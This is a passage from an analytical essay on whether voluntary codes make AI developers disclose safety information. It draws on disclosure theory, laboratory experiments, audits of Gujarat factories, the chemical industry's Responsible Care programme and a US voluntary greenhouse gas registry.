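The results depend on the rival believing it can still catch up. If the lead is too great, news of progress discourages the rival, so advanced laboratories have a reason to announce it. Ding's warnings also give no direct information about a model's abilities, whereas Anthropic's came with benchmark results. Ding says public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

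### Does anyone punish silence?

Unravelling depends on customers, investors or regulators treating a silent company worse. This assumption is probably the weakest one for AI. A business choosing a model cares about price and performance, and much of the risk falls on people who never bought the model.

Even customers who care about safety may choose a chatbot that sounds careful over one with a thorough safety report. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI firms can gain more users through sycophancy and signs of trustworthiness than through information that helps users check a model's output. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people are less suspicious of nondisclosure than the theory requires.

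Grossman acknowledges in a footnote that a house can have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know which to ask about. He thinks broad disclosure laws are presumably meant to solve this problem, but warns that they can also overwhelm buyers with irrelevant detail. Buyers of AI models face the same problem, and the list of possible defects keeps growing.

In one outcome of Milgrom's model, the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom dismisses this outcome because a sensible buyer wouldn't ignore precise information. It is more plausible when reading a report takes hours and someone other than the buyer would suffer the harm.

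### What a code can add

A code can limit selective reporting by fixing which topics a company covers and in what form. If every signatory has to report the same ten tests, no signatory can run 40 and report only its ten best results. Readers can also compare companies more easily, which makes them more likely to react to what companies disclose.

A code can also reveal which firms are withholding test results. If signatories have to list every test they ran, including those whose results they withhold, firms 4 and 5 can no longer pass for untested firms. The public then assumes that a tested but silent firm has a risk of 4.5, so firm 4 discloses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for outside evaluators, in which a developer's contract could let it block publication of an evaluator's findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates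 of the review. A reader who learned that evaluators had spent two months on a model's hacking abilities and published nothing would at least know to ask what they found.

A code can increase disclosure without reducing its cost, by changing which firms the public expects to disclose. With a disclosure cost of 1.2, the five-firm example has a second stable outcome, in which firm 3 also discloses. If the public already expects firm 3 to disclose, it assumes that a silent firm is firm 4 or 5, with an average risk of 4.5. Firm 3 then prefers to disclose, because its risk of 3 plus the disclosure cost is only 4.2. A code that persuaded the public to expect a report from firm 3 could therefore move the market from two disclosing firms to three.

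Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) show in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* that public information from other sources can lead a firm to disclose more itself. Their model describes a firm and its shareholders, so it offers only loose support for combining a code with, for example, independent test results.

### Smoke screens and free riders

A code can also reduce disclosure if signing it becomes a substitute for releasing information. King and Lenox developed this argument in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, about Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and a board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

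King and Lenox point out that when companies choose their own responses to public pressure, outsiders can use the differences to tell careful companies from careless ones. When every company adopts the same code, those differences disappear behind what they call a "smoke screen". Membership also offers some protection after an accident, because a company can cite it as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Companies with the most to hide have the most to gain from this protection, so they may be especially keen to join, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also be tempted to complete the paperwork without doing the work the code calls for, a form of moral hazard.

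In the five-firm example, suppose signing a code is free, nobody checks what signatories publish, and the public still treats every signatory as a 2. Firm 1 was bearing 2.2 by disclosing and firm 2 3.2, so both now do better by signing and publishing nothing of substance, and all real disclosure ends.

The trick stops working if the public notices that all five firms have signed and goes back to assuming that each has the average risk of 3. Firm 1 then has a reason to disclose again. King and Lenox likewise say that the smoke screen lasts only while outsiders find it very hard to judge how members perform. Outsiders could have that difficulty with AI risks for a long time.

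Free riding is a separate problem that can affect even honest companies. Members of an industry share a reputation. All AI developers benefit if the industry looks open, but the public and lawmakers may turn against all of them if one developer's model causes a disaster. A company that publishes an alarming test result gets the bad publicity alone, while rivals that disclose nothing share the credit for openness, so each company would rather the others disclosed.

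Mancur Olson's theory of collective action predicts that this problem is less severe in small groups, where one or two members may gain enough to bear the cost alone. King and Lenox give the example of DuPont, which was so large that it could benefit enough from a better image for the chemical industry to justify its efforts even if others contributed nothing. The few companies at the AI frontier may be in a similar position. But a company that gains this much from openness would probably disclose even without a code.

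King and Lenox also present the argument of other scholars that codes can work without penalties. Executives may be embarrassed if their peers see their company lagging behind, staff may come to see the code's practices as normal, and members can copy one another's methods. Copying seems the most plausible of these for AI disclosure, because a company that is willing to publish a system card but has never written one can benefit from a template even without the threat of penalties.

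### Codes as clubs

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, who studied environmental programmes in the 2000s, treat a voluntary code as a club. A club offers members a benefit that outsiders can't have, usually a reputation for behaving better than the law requires, and companies have no reason to join without it. But members may be tempted to keep the benefit while breaking the rules, so the club needs monitoring and sanctions. The strongest clubs in their account have outside audits, publish the findings and punish members that fail.

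The logic fits into a short formula. Let *B* be what membership is worth, *C* the cost of keeping the promises, and *p* the chance that the club catches a member that breaks them. If the only penalty is expulsion, a member that keeps its promises gets *B* − *C*, and one that breaks them gets (1 − *p*)*B* on average. Members therefore keep their promises when

*C* < *pB*.

If membership is worth 10 and honest reporting costs 4, the club has to catch and expel more than 40% of cheats to make honesty worthwhile. If it catches only 10%, members will keep only promises that cost less than 1. A fine would help, but a company can leave a voluntary club rather than pay. King and Lenox add that competition law often limits the penalties an industry association can impose. Tougher rules also raise the cost of complying (*C*), which drives some companies away, although they can raise the benefit of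 membership (*B*) by making it more credible.

By this standard, most of the AI codes are weak clubs, because nobody monitors compliance and few customers would care whether a company had signed. The EU code is closer to a strong club, because signing has a legal benefit and the AI Office can check compliance. However, this arrangement gives companies more reason to inform the regulator than the public.

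### Codes that head off a law

Companies may also sign a code to avoid being regulated by law. In a model published in 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett assume that campaigners can get a law passed, but only by spending money and effort. An industry can prevent this by voluntarily improving its behaviour just enough that campaigners no longer think a law is worth what they would have to spend.

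Suppose a disclosure law is worth 10 to campaigners and winning it would cost them 4, so they can gain 6 by fighting for it. If the industry adopts a code worth slightly more than 6 to them, they do better by accepting it. If winning the law would cost 8, a code worth slightly more than 2 is enough, and if it would cost more than 10, the industry needn't offer anything.

The threat of a law can make companies put real effort into a voluntary code, and the easier the law would be to pass, the better the code. But the same code can also prevent a stronger law. If the code is worth 6 and the law would have been worth 10, the code is better than nothing but 4 worse than the law. Campaigners don't mind, because the code saves them the effort of fighting for the law, but people who would have benefited from the law without campaigning for it lose out.

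The hopeful reading also assumes that campaigners know how much the code will achieve. If it achieves much less than they expect, the industry has blocked the law while giving up very little. AI codes carry this risk because their wording is vague and outsiders can check so little. Companies can also let a code lapse once politicians lose interest, while a law usually stays in force until someone repeals it.

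### When each account predicts more disclosure

These accounts lead to different predictions, and some of them can be tested without knowing what companies were thinking.

| Account | A code should raise disclosure when | Evidence against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Unravelling with a cost | It makes disclosure cheaper, or makes readers expect it; companies of middling risk respond most | Most of the rise comes from the safest companies |
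| Uncertainty about what companies know | Signatories have to list the tests they ran | Companies publish the lists, but no more results than before |
| Fear of helping rivals | The company's lead is either small or too large to catch | Companies in close races publish dangerous findings as readily as companies that are far behind |
| Smoke screen | Outsiders can already judge how members perform | Signatories disclose more, even though nobody can check them |
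| Club | Members get a valuable benefit and lose it if an auditor finds a breach | Codes without checks or sanctions work as well as codes with them |
| Heading off a law | A law looks likely, and campaigners can judge the code | Disclosure stays the same when the threat of a law grows or fades |

The accounts' predictions differ most clearly for an unmonitored code that companies sign while a law looks likely. Under the club account, such a code should achieve little. If companies are trying to head off the law, disclosure should rise while the threat lasts and fall once it has gone. If the code mainly taught companies how to write a good report, the improvement should outlast the threat. Canada's code could provide a small test, because the bill it was meant to precede lapsed in January 2025. If its signatories' disclosure fell after that date, with no similar drop among comparable companies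 elsewhere, that would suggest that the prospect of a law had accounted for much of their earlier disclosure.

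## Laboratory and field experiments on disclosure and auditing

Unravelling depends on people treating silence as bad news. Economists can test whether people do so with laboratory games that meet the theory's other assumptions: disclosure is free, nobody can lie, and everyone knows that the other player has something to report. The best evidence on auditing comes from factories in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

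### Do people read silence as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a game that other researchers have since adapted. A sender privately sees a number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The number stands for the quality of a product or, in the case of an AI model, its safety. The sender earns

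110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4

points, so a higher guess always pays more. The receiver's formula has the true number in place of the 5, so the receiver does best by guessing correctly. A guess of 2 pays the sender about 17 points, and a guess of 2.5 pays about 38. A sender with a 2 therefore has a good reason to keep quiet if the receiver is likely to guess even slightly too high.

If receivers were as suspicious as Grossman and Milgrom assume, only senders with a 1 would stay silent. Jin and colleagues found instead that senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. On average, senders accurately predicted the receivers' guesses, so they seem to have withheld numbers because doing so earned them more. Many receivers were not suspicious enough, at least without repeated feedback.

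Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, closely replicated the no-feedback game with students in Nottingham and added a version in which two senders competed for one receiver. The table shows the share of senders who revealed each number.

| Sender's number | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
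| 5 | 97% | 98% |

When there was only one sender, the sender stayed silent 42% of the time, although only 18% of the numbers were 1s. The unreported numbers averaged 1.85, and receivers guessed 2.29 on average, an error of less than half a point. Someone who thought silence meant nothing would have guessed 3, so receivers did most of the reasoning that the theory predicts.

That was enough to prevent complete unravelling. A sender who revealed a 2 could expect a guess of 2, while a sender who stayed silent received an average guess of 2.29. Senders with a 3 did better by revealing it, and most of them revealed it. If people judge AI companies in the same way, companies with poor or fairly poor results benefit from silence, and the safest ones will publish anyway.

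Sheth also asked receivers how often they thought senders revealed each number. Receivers were right about the low numbers but underestimated how often senders revealed the middle and high ones, so they overestimated the numbers that silent senders were hiding. A code could perhaps correct this by publishing how many signatories reported each safety test, though Sheth didn't test that remedy. A reader who knows that nearly every company with a good result publishes it has less reason to assume that a silent company has one too.

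Sheth cites a 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which buyers learned with experience to assume the worst about what sellers hadn't disclosed. But Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, who review more recent experiments, conclude that unravelling is generally incomplete. Learning is also likely to be slower outside the laboratory, because a customer who isn't bothered by a missing section on cyberattacks may never find out what the company's tests showed, and so has no reason to become more suspicious.

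### Competition between senders

In Sheth's two-sender game, the receiver guessed both senders' numbers and then picked a preferred sender, who had a 75% chance of being the one who got paid. Competition made senders with a 2 or a 3 much more willing to reveal their number. Receivers' average guess for a silent sender barely changed from the one-sender game, at 2.23, although silent senders' actual average had fallen to 1.62, so the receivers' error was larger. They still earned more overall because they had to guess less often.

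Disclosure rose because, when one sender revealed a number and the other left it blank, receivers almost always chose the one who revealed it. This is encouraging for codes, since customers could reward disclosure without working out what a company's silence implies. A government could, for example, refuse to buy any model that comes without a system card.

But Sheth's receivers earned money for accurate guesses, so a sender who revealed a number was more useful to them. Buyers of AI models often have no such financial stake in the risks, and competition for their business might even discourage developers from publishing anything that could deter them.

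Competition also works less well if sellers can choose which facts to show. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang found in an auction experiment (*Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*) that competition increased disclosure, but sellers often reported selectively and buyers didn't fully allow for this. Sheth describes an earlier paper by Penczynski and Zhang in which buyers were no better off under competition despite the extra disclosure. Readers of a system card could likewise fail to allow for a developer reporting only its best test results.

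### Vague messages

A company may also publish something true but uninformative. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, studied this with 158 people in Munich, using a game in which senders each had a number from 0 to 5. In one version, senders could report any range that contained their number. In the other, they had to give the exact number or say nothing.

Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could be vague, against 51.5% when they had to be exact. The higher rate alone does not show that the looser rule worked better, because vague messages misled some receivers. The most common message from a sender with a 2 was "2 to 5". Some receivers realized that the range hid a low number and guessed the bottom of it. Others guessed the middle, 3.5, as if the sender had no reason to choose that range.

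Deversi and colleagues classed 43% of receivers as naive, and these receivers made smaller mistakes when senders had to be exact. Across all receivers, requiring exact messages had no statistically significant advantage. An advantage appeared only when the researchers restricted the analysis to the 70% of rounds in which senders had played as the theory predicts, a choice they made after seeing the data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that vague messages mislead naive receivers, but weaker evidence that banning vague messages leaves receivers as a whole better informed. Players learned the true number after every round, and receivers became harder to fool over time.

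A statement that a model "remains below our high-risk threshold" works much like "2 to 5", because it is equally true of a harmless model and one that just missed the threshold. If a code accepts such statements, more companies may "disclose" while many readers underestimate the risk. A code that requires actual scores would probably produce fewer but more useful reports.

### When the company picks and pays its auditor

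Readers who can't judge a company's report themselves could rely on an auditor if the auditor tells the truth. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors did so at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, most of which were textile factories.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Auditors needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for a false report. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile factory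 cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half the plants and changed their audit rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

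Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked some of the plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had reported only 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, whereas the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

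The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules. The new system is therefore unlikely to have simply attracted more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditor, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without the checks, since an auditor could have pocketed the extra money.

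Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. However, the researchers had good reason to believe those readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations.

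Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because accurate information changed what plants did where the regulator was ready to act on it. The regulator seldom threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a plant was slightly over the limit, but usually did when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

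### What Gujarat implies for audits of AI developers

Under the White House Accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old rules. Stricter qualifications alone would not make audits honest, since Gujarat's auditors had to meet them and many still filed false readings. An AI code would also need to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors and have someone check the auditors' work.

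AI auditors may have more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution-testing firm in Surat, because there are few of them and their clients are famous. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few firms, but say recent American experience suggests these incentives aren't enough without regulatory oversight.

An AI audit would be easier to check than a pollution audit in one respect, because a second team could run the same tests on the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Repeating the tests would expose invented results but not a weak test, since both teams would get the same reassuring answer. For most of what they examine, auditors of AI risks also lack the standard measurement methods and legal limits that auditors in Gujarat had for each pollutant.

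Better audits also did not lead more plants to report. In the first year, 70% of the plants under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 74% of the others. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The audits went to the regulator rather than the public, so the Gujarat experiment provides evidence about whether reports are accurate, but little about whether companies will publish them.

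Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants had avoided submitting an audit, even though the penalty could be closure. The AI companies whose audits the public most needs to see might likewise avoid a voluntary code with strict audits.

### Experiments on AI codes themselves

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of whether asking, reminding or ranking AI developers makes them disclose more. There also seems to be no experiment on how people interpret missing safety information about an AI model.

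A second experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could show one group of corporate buyers a system card with no section on biological risks, and another group the same card with a line stating that the company had tested for these risks and withheld the results. If the second group rated the model as riskier, that would support making signatories list the tests they ran. If neither group was concerned, that would be a bad sign for any code that relies on public pressure.

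Researchers could test disclosure requests on the many small developers on Hugging Face. They could write to a random half of those with gaps in their model cards, then compare how many in each half filled them. But the result might not apply to OpenAI or Google. A small developer may have left out a section because nobody thought of writing it, in which case a reminder is enough. At a large company, lawyers and executives have probably discussed what to leave out.

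The laboratory games can't establish how executives at large AI developers decide what to disclose. Sheth's players earned about £12 each, and a sender who revealed a low number lost a few points. A large developer also has to consider lawsuits and rivals. Since people withheld bad news even in games without those concerns, large developers probably wouldn't disclose everything unprompted, but the games don't measure how much a code would change what they disclose.

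A trial on the leading companies themselves would be limited by how few of them there are. Suppose the White House had picked three of the Accord's six companies at random and asked only those three to publish their audits. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if the request had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that the three chosen were the three that disclosed most. The clearest possible result would therefore only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance, and that assumes the other three companies ignored what their rivals were doing.

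## Chemical companies and power utilities: members compared with non-members

The White House Accord's six companies are too few for a convincing trial, but the American chemical industry has well over a thousand firms. About 130 of them belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, so researchers could follow members and non-members for years. They mostly measured pollution, which is conduct rather than disclosure. The evidence on disclosure comes from a telephone survey of chemical plants and a comparison of power companies' reports to a voluntary climate registry with their fuel records.

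### What the chemical companies promised

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to protect its own reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

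Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. One principle was to report chemical hazards promptly to officials, employees, customers and the public, so the programme was partly a disclosure code.

King and Lenox point out that members set their own targets for reducing waste and releases, so a programme to use less office paper could have satisfied the requirement. Each member's chief executive signed its yearly self-assessment, but when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

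### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members at 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the yearly releases of listed chemicals that American law requires factories to report. To allow for differences in toxicity, they gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size and branch of the industry.

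At the outset, members were larger and better known than other firms (King and Lenox asked MBA students which names they recognised). They were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and tended to be in dirtier lines of business. Comparing pollution levels would have made the code look bad whatever its effect, so King and Lenox compared how fast firms improved.

One model adjusts for size, past pollution and the other measured characteristics. In it, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. But this model can't adjust for unmeasured characteristics, such as the age of a firm's equipment. Another model gives each firm its own baseline, which removes differences between firms that stay constant over time. In that model, the members' disadvantage was not statistically significant.

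The disadvantage may still exist. Among firms, the estimate grew to 0.070, but the margin of error nearly tripled because this model relies mainly on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Among individual plants, however, the estimate shrank from 0.021 to 0.009.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much each group's yearly rate of reduction changed after 1989.

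| Model | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, adjusted for measured differences | +10.8 points | +1.7 points |
| Firms, each with its own baseline | +11.9 points | +1.1 points |
| Plants, adjusted for measured differences | +13.1 points | +5.7 points |
| Plants, each with its own baseline | +19.3 points | +10.7 points |

The gap between members and non-members is statistically significant in every row, including the two that use a separate baseline for each firm or plant. In the firm-level data, members improved hardly any faster than before, while non-members' improvement sped up considerably. In the plant-level data, members' improvement also sped up, but by less than non-members'.

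One possible explanation, which King and Lenox suggest, is that Responsible Care turned campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the comparison understates what the code achieved. The "before" period is also only three years, which is too short to show whether the two groups had been changing at the same rate.

### Correcting for who joins

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger considered this evidence inconclusive because few firms had changed their membership and because King and Lenox had used inconsistently reported production figures to estimate plants' size in earlier years. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

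Their own study followed 2,735 plants, owned by 1,523 firms, from 1988 to 2001. To correct for selection, they used the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. For example, if local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up its plant there, Dow will have to make the improvements anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

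Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore predicted whether a firm would join from the characteristics of its other plants, including how much of their pollution fell under strict federal rules, how dirty their branches of the industry were, and who lived nearby. They then estimated the effect of membership using only the part of membership that such outside factors could predict. About a quarter of the sample belonged to firms with only one plant. For those, they used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

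The method fails if plants in the same firm learn from each other. If Dow's engineers applied in Louisiana what they had learned in New Jersey, the pressure in New Jersey would have reduced pollution in Louisiana whether or not Dow had joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that this effect was negligible. Their statistical tests gave no sign of a problem, but such tests can't prove the assumption.

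Without the correction, member plants released about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than other plants. With it, the difference fell to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the kind of firm that joined. The plausible range for the effect of membership ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any reduction was probably small. Some versions of the analysis showed a statistically significant increase of 7% to 9%.

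In a revised study published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and found worse results. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when plants were cutting theirs by about 4% a year on average. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, rose by 15.1%. The estimate changed too much between versions to be a good guide to the size of the effect, but neither version contains evidence that membership reduced pollution on average.

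A company that feels the code protects it from criticism might well put less effort into cutting pollution. But the inventory consists of companies' own reports, and King and Lenox acknowledge that members may also have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. If membership gradually made companies count their releases more thoroughly, some of the apparent rise in pollution would be a rise in disclosure. Neither study can rule this out. Any count of AI incidents will have the same problem, because a developer that starts to log its failures properly will seem to be getting worse.

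### Why anyone could check

These results apply only loosely to disclosure, because companies that ignored a promise to pollute less might still have kept an easier promise to publish more. The studies also depended on mandatory disclosure, since their pollution figures came from the reporting law and not from Responsible Care. The law covered any factory with at least ten employees that handled enough of a listed chemical. King and Lenox remark that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". This is currently true of AI, because no database covers the test results and incidents of every large developer in the same units. Researchers who want to know whether signatories behave better therefore have to rely largely on what developers choose to publish.

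### Telephoning the plants

In 1998 the Public Interest Research Groups (PIRG), a network of American consumer and environmental campaigners, tested the chemical industry's openness by telephone. A former president of the chemical association had said that the industry was asking people to "track us" rather than trust it. PIRG's staff and volunteers called 187 member plants in 25 states, choosing up to ten plants with the largest toxic releases in each state (LaPlante, 1998, *Trust Us, Don't Track Us*).

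The callers asked for the person named as the plant's public contact under the federal reporting law, and tried at least three times. They had seven questions:

- which chemicals that might cause cancer or birth defects the plant had brought in and shipped out, and in what quantities
- which of these chemicals its workers were exposed to
- whether its products contained toxic chemicals, and how much
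- whether it had had transport accidents in the past five years
- whether it had published its emergency plans
- whether it planned to reduce its use of toxic chemicals, and had published the plan
- whether it tracked how toxic materials moved through the site

| Result | Plants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reached | 72 | 39% |
| Reached, but answered nothing | 33 | 18% |
| Answered some questions | 40 | 21% |
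| Answered every question | 42 | 22% |

Responses varied widely. A contact in Georgia laughed and said, "You're kidding, right?" One in Delaware tracked the caller down at work and threatened to discredit him. A laboratory in Indiana and a chemical company in New Hampshire posted extra material to make sure their answers were complete.

In LaPlante's plant-by-plant results, 36 of the 40 partly helpful plants would say whether they planned to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but only 12 would give any information about the suspected carcinogens entering and leaving the site. The plants were much more willing to discuss their procedures than their hazards, although some of the people on the phone may not have had the figures. Readers of AI safety documents should probably expect the same tendency, since a company can describe its testing process at length without publishing an awkward result.

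The survey has serious gaps as evidence on codes. PIRG was campaigning for a stronger reporting law at the time, so a poor result for the voluntary code suited it. It called no non-members, so the survey can't show whether members were more open than other chemical companies. PIRG had run a similar survey in 1992, but LaPlante gives no figures from it to show a trend. An unanswered call is also different from a refusal, and 71% of the 115 plants that callers reached gave at least a partial answer.

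PIRG was generous in other ways, counting partial answers as answers and not checking whether any of them were true. Its callers also didn't say whom they worked for, because in test calls plants had often been less forthcoming, and sometimes hostile, once they heard PIRG's name. The survey therefore gives a fair idea of what an ordinary neighbour would have learned. It shows that nine years of Responsible Care had not made members reliably open, but it can't show that the code had no effect.

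The industry also lobbied to limit disclosure, despite its promise of openness. According to LaPlante, the association sued to keep 152 chemicals off the federal reporting list and opposed a requirement to report how plants used chemicals. PBS's *Trade Secrets* describes how big manufacturers promoted state laws that let a company keep pollution problems secret if it had found them in its own audit. At least 25 states passed such a law.

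The laws, which offered companies secrecy as well as protection from penalties, made no difference to how many companies disclosed violations and cleaned them up, according to a 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures cited by PBS. Supporters had argued that companies would look harder for problems, and fix them, if they had nothing to fear from finding them. People make a similar case for protecting AI developers that report dangerous findings. The study is only indirect evidence for AI, because a law that offered protection only in return for publication, rather than alongside secrecy, might work better.

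### Reported reductions and rising emissions

The US government's voluntary greenhouse gas registry is a closer parallel to an AI disclosure code than Responsible Care is, because companies that joined committed only to reporting. Congress created the registry in 1992, and it opened in 1995. Companies could hope for good publicity, better relations with regulators and perhaps credit for early emissions cuts if a climate law passed. Some consultants advised that joining might also help delay such a law.

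The Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) describes the original rules as "intentionally flexible to encourage the broadest possible participation". Participants could choose which gases to report and whether to report their total emissions, their reductions or just one project. They could also measure a reduction against a past year or against an estimate of what emissions would otherwise have been.

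Judged by the number of documents, this worked well. *Testimony of Jay Hakes* reports that participation rose from 108 organisations for 1994 to 187 for 1998, about 71% of them electric utilities, and that the number of projects more than doubled to 1,507. But only 65 of the 187 submitted a report covering the whole organisation. The power industry's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 20% between 1990 and 1999, according to the environmental group NRDC, even as 100 power companies were reporting reductions.

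A rising total doesn't prove that the claimed reductions were illusory, because emissions might have risen even more without them. But researchers could check each power company's claims, because the law required utilities to report their fuel use to a federal regulator. A company officer had to certify the figures, an independent accountant had to check them, and false figures could bring heavy penalties.

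Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, explain how they turned fuel into emissions. Each fuel contains a known amount of carbon per unit of energy, and power stations in those years had no practical way to capture it, so nearly all of it went up the chimney. Multiplying the carbon by 3.7 gives the weight of carbon dioxide. They then compared the reduction a company reported (*R*) with its actual reduction (*A*):

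(*R* − *A*) / *R*.

The score is zero if the reported and actual reductions match, positive if the company overstated its reduction and negative if it understated it. Suppose a utility's emissions rise from 10 million tonnes to 11 million because its customers use more electricity, but it reports only the 0.3 million tonnes it saved by upgrading a coal plant. Its actual reduction is −1 million tonnes, so its score is (0.3 + 1) / 0.3, or about 4.3. Every figure in its report may be correct, but someone who read only the report would think its emissions had fallen.

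The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) gives results from an early version of Kim and Lyon's research. Of 550 reports to the registry, 323 came from companies whose emissions had increased. Lyon said the companies were taking advantage of lax and inconsistent rules, not lying. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) found that participants as a group reported reductions while their total emissions rose, and that non-participants' emissions fell.

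Participants in the registry tended to be large utilities facing growing demand, while the others were smaller and growing slowly, so the rise in participants' emissions does not show that joining the registry caused it. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on carbon intensity, the ratio of emissions to output. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih studied manufacturers in the same registry, corrected for selection, and also found little benefit. Resources for the Future's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* describes its evidence as mixed.

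Kim and Lyon's findings about who joined are less certain because they differ between versions of the paper. In the 2007 version, participants were more likely to come from states with many members of environmental groups. In the 2011 version, pressure from environmental groups made companies less likely to join, which Kim and Lyon took to mean that the groups saw the registry as greenwash.

In Kim and Lyon's 2014 study of 54 participating utilities between 1995 and 2003, many overstated their reductions, but many others understated them. Kim and Lyon think that growing utilities exaggerated because they needed permits and goodwill, while less profitable ones in deregulated markets played down their green spending to avoid annoying shareholders. Both tendencies were weaker where outsiders paid closer attention. Some of the understatement may have been unintentional, however. If a utility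 reports one small project in a year when its sales fall, its actual reduction will exceed its reported one.

The freedom the registry gave companies over scope and baseline is worrying for AI codes. A developer could accurately report that its new model refuses more dangerous requests than the last one, while total harm rises because ten times as many people use the model or because it can do far more. The developer could also choose whichever earlier model makes the new one look best. Kim and Lyon could expose this kind of reporting in the power industry only because legally required reporting provided a second set of figures.

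The government tightened the rules in 2006, requiring companies to report reductions for the whole company instead of selected projects. The new rules also covered record-keeping, certification and independent verification. The registry stopped operating in 2011 when its funding was cut, which left little time to test the stricter rules. In 2025 the Energy Department proposed to rescind the rules on certification and verification. *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), written on behalf of a free-market advocacy group, supports the proposal.

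Voluntary climate figures are still unreliable. *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025) describes an analysis of reports that 724 large American companies produced between 2010 and 2024. Companies often revised their earlier estimates, usually upwards. Public revisions are better than leaving the errors in place, but the original figures had already misled anyone who relied on them.

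### Certification and the industry's reply

From 2002, Responsible Care required third-party certification in the United States. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalls that the industry at first resisted his research with Lenox, then replaced the programme's leaders, brought in outside verification and set up a system to help and discipline members that fell short. He writes that later research "seems to suggest" that the changes had a positive effect.

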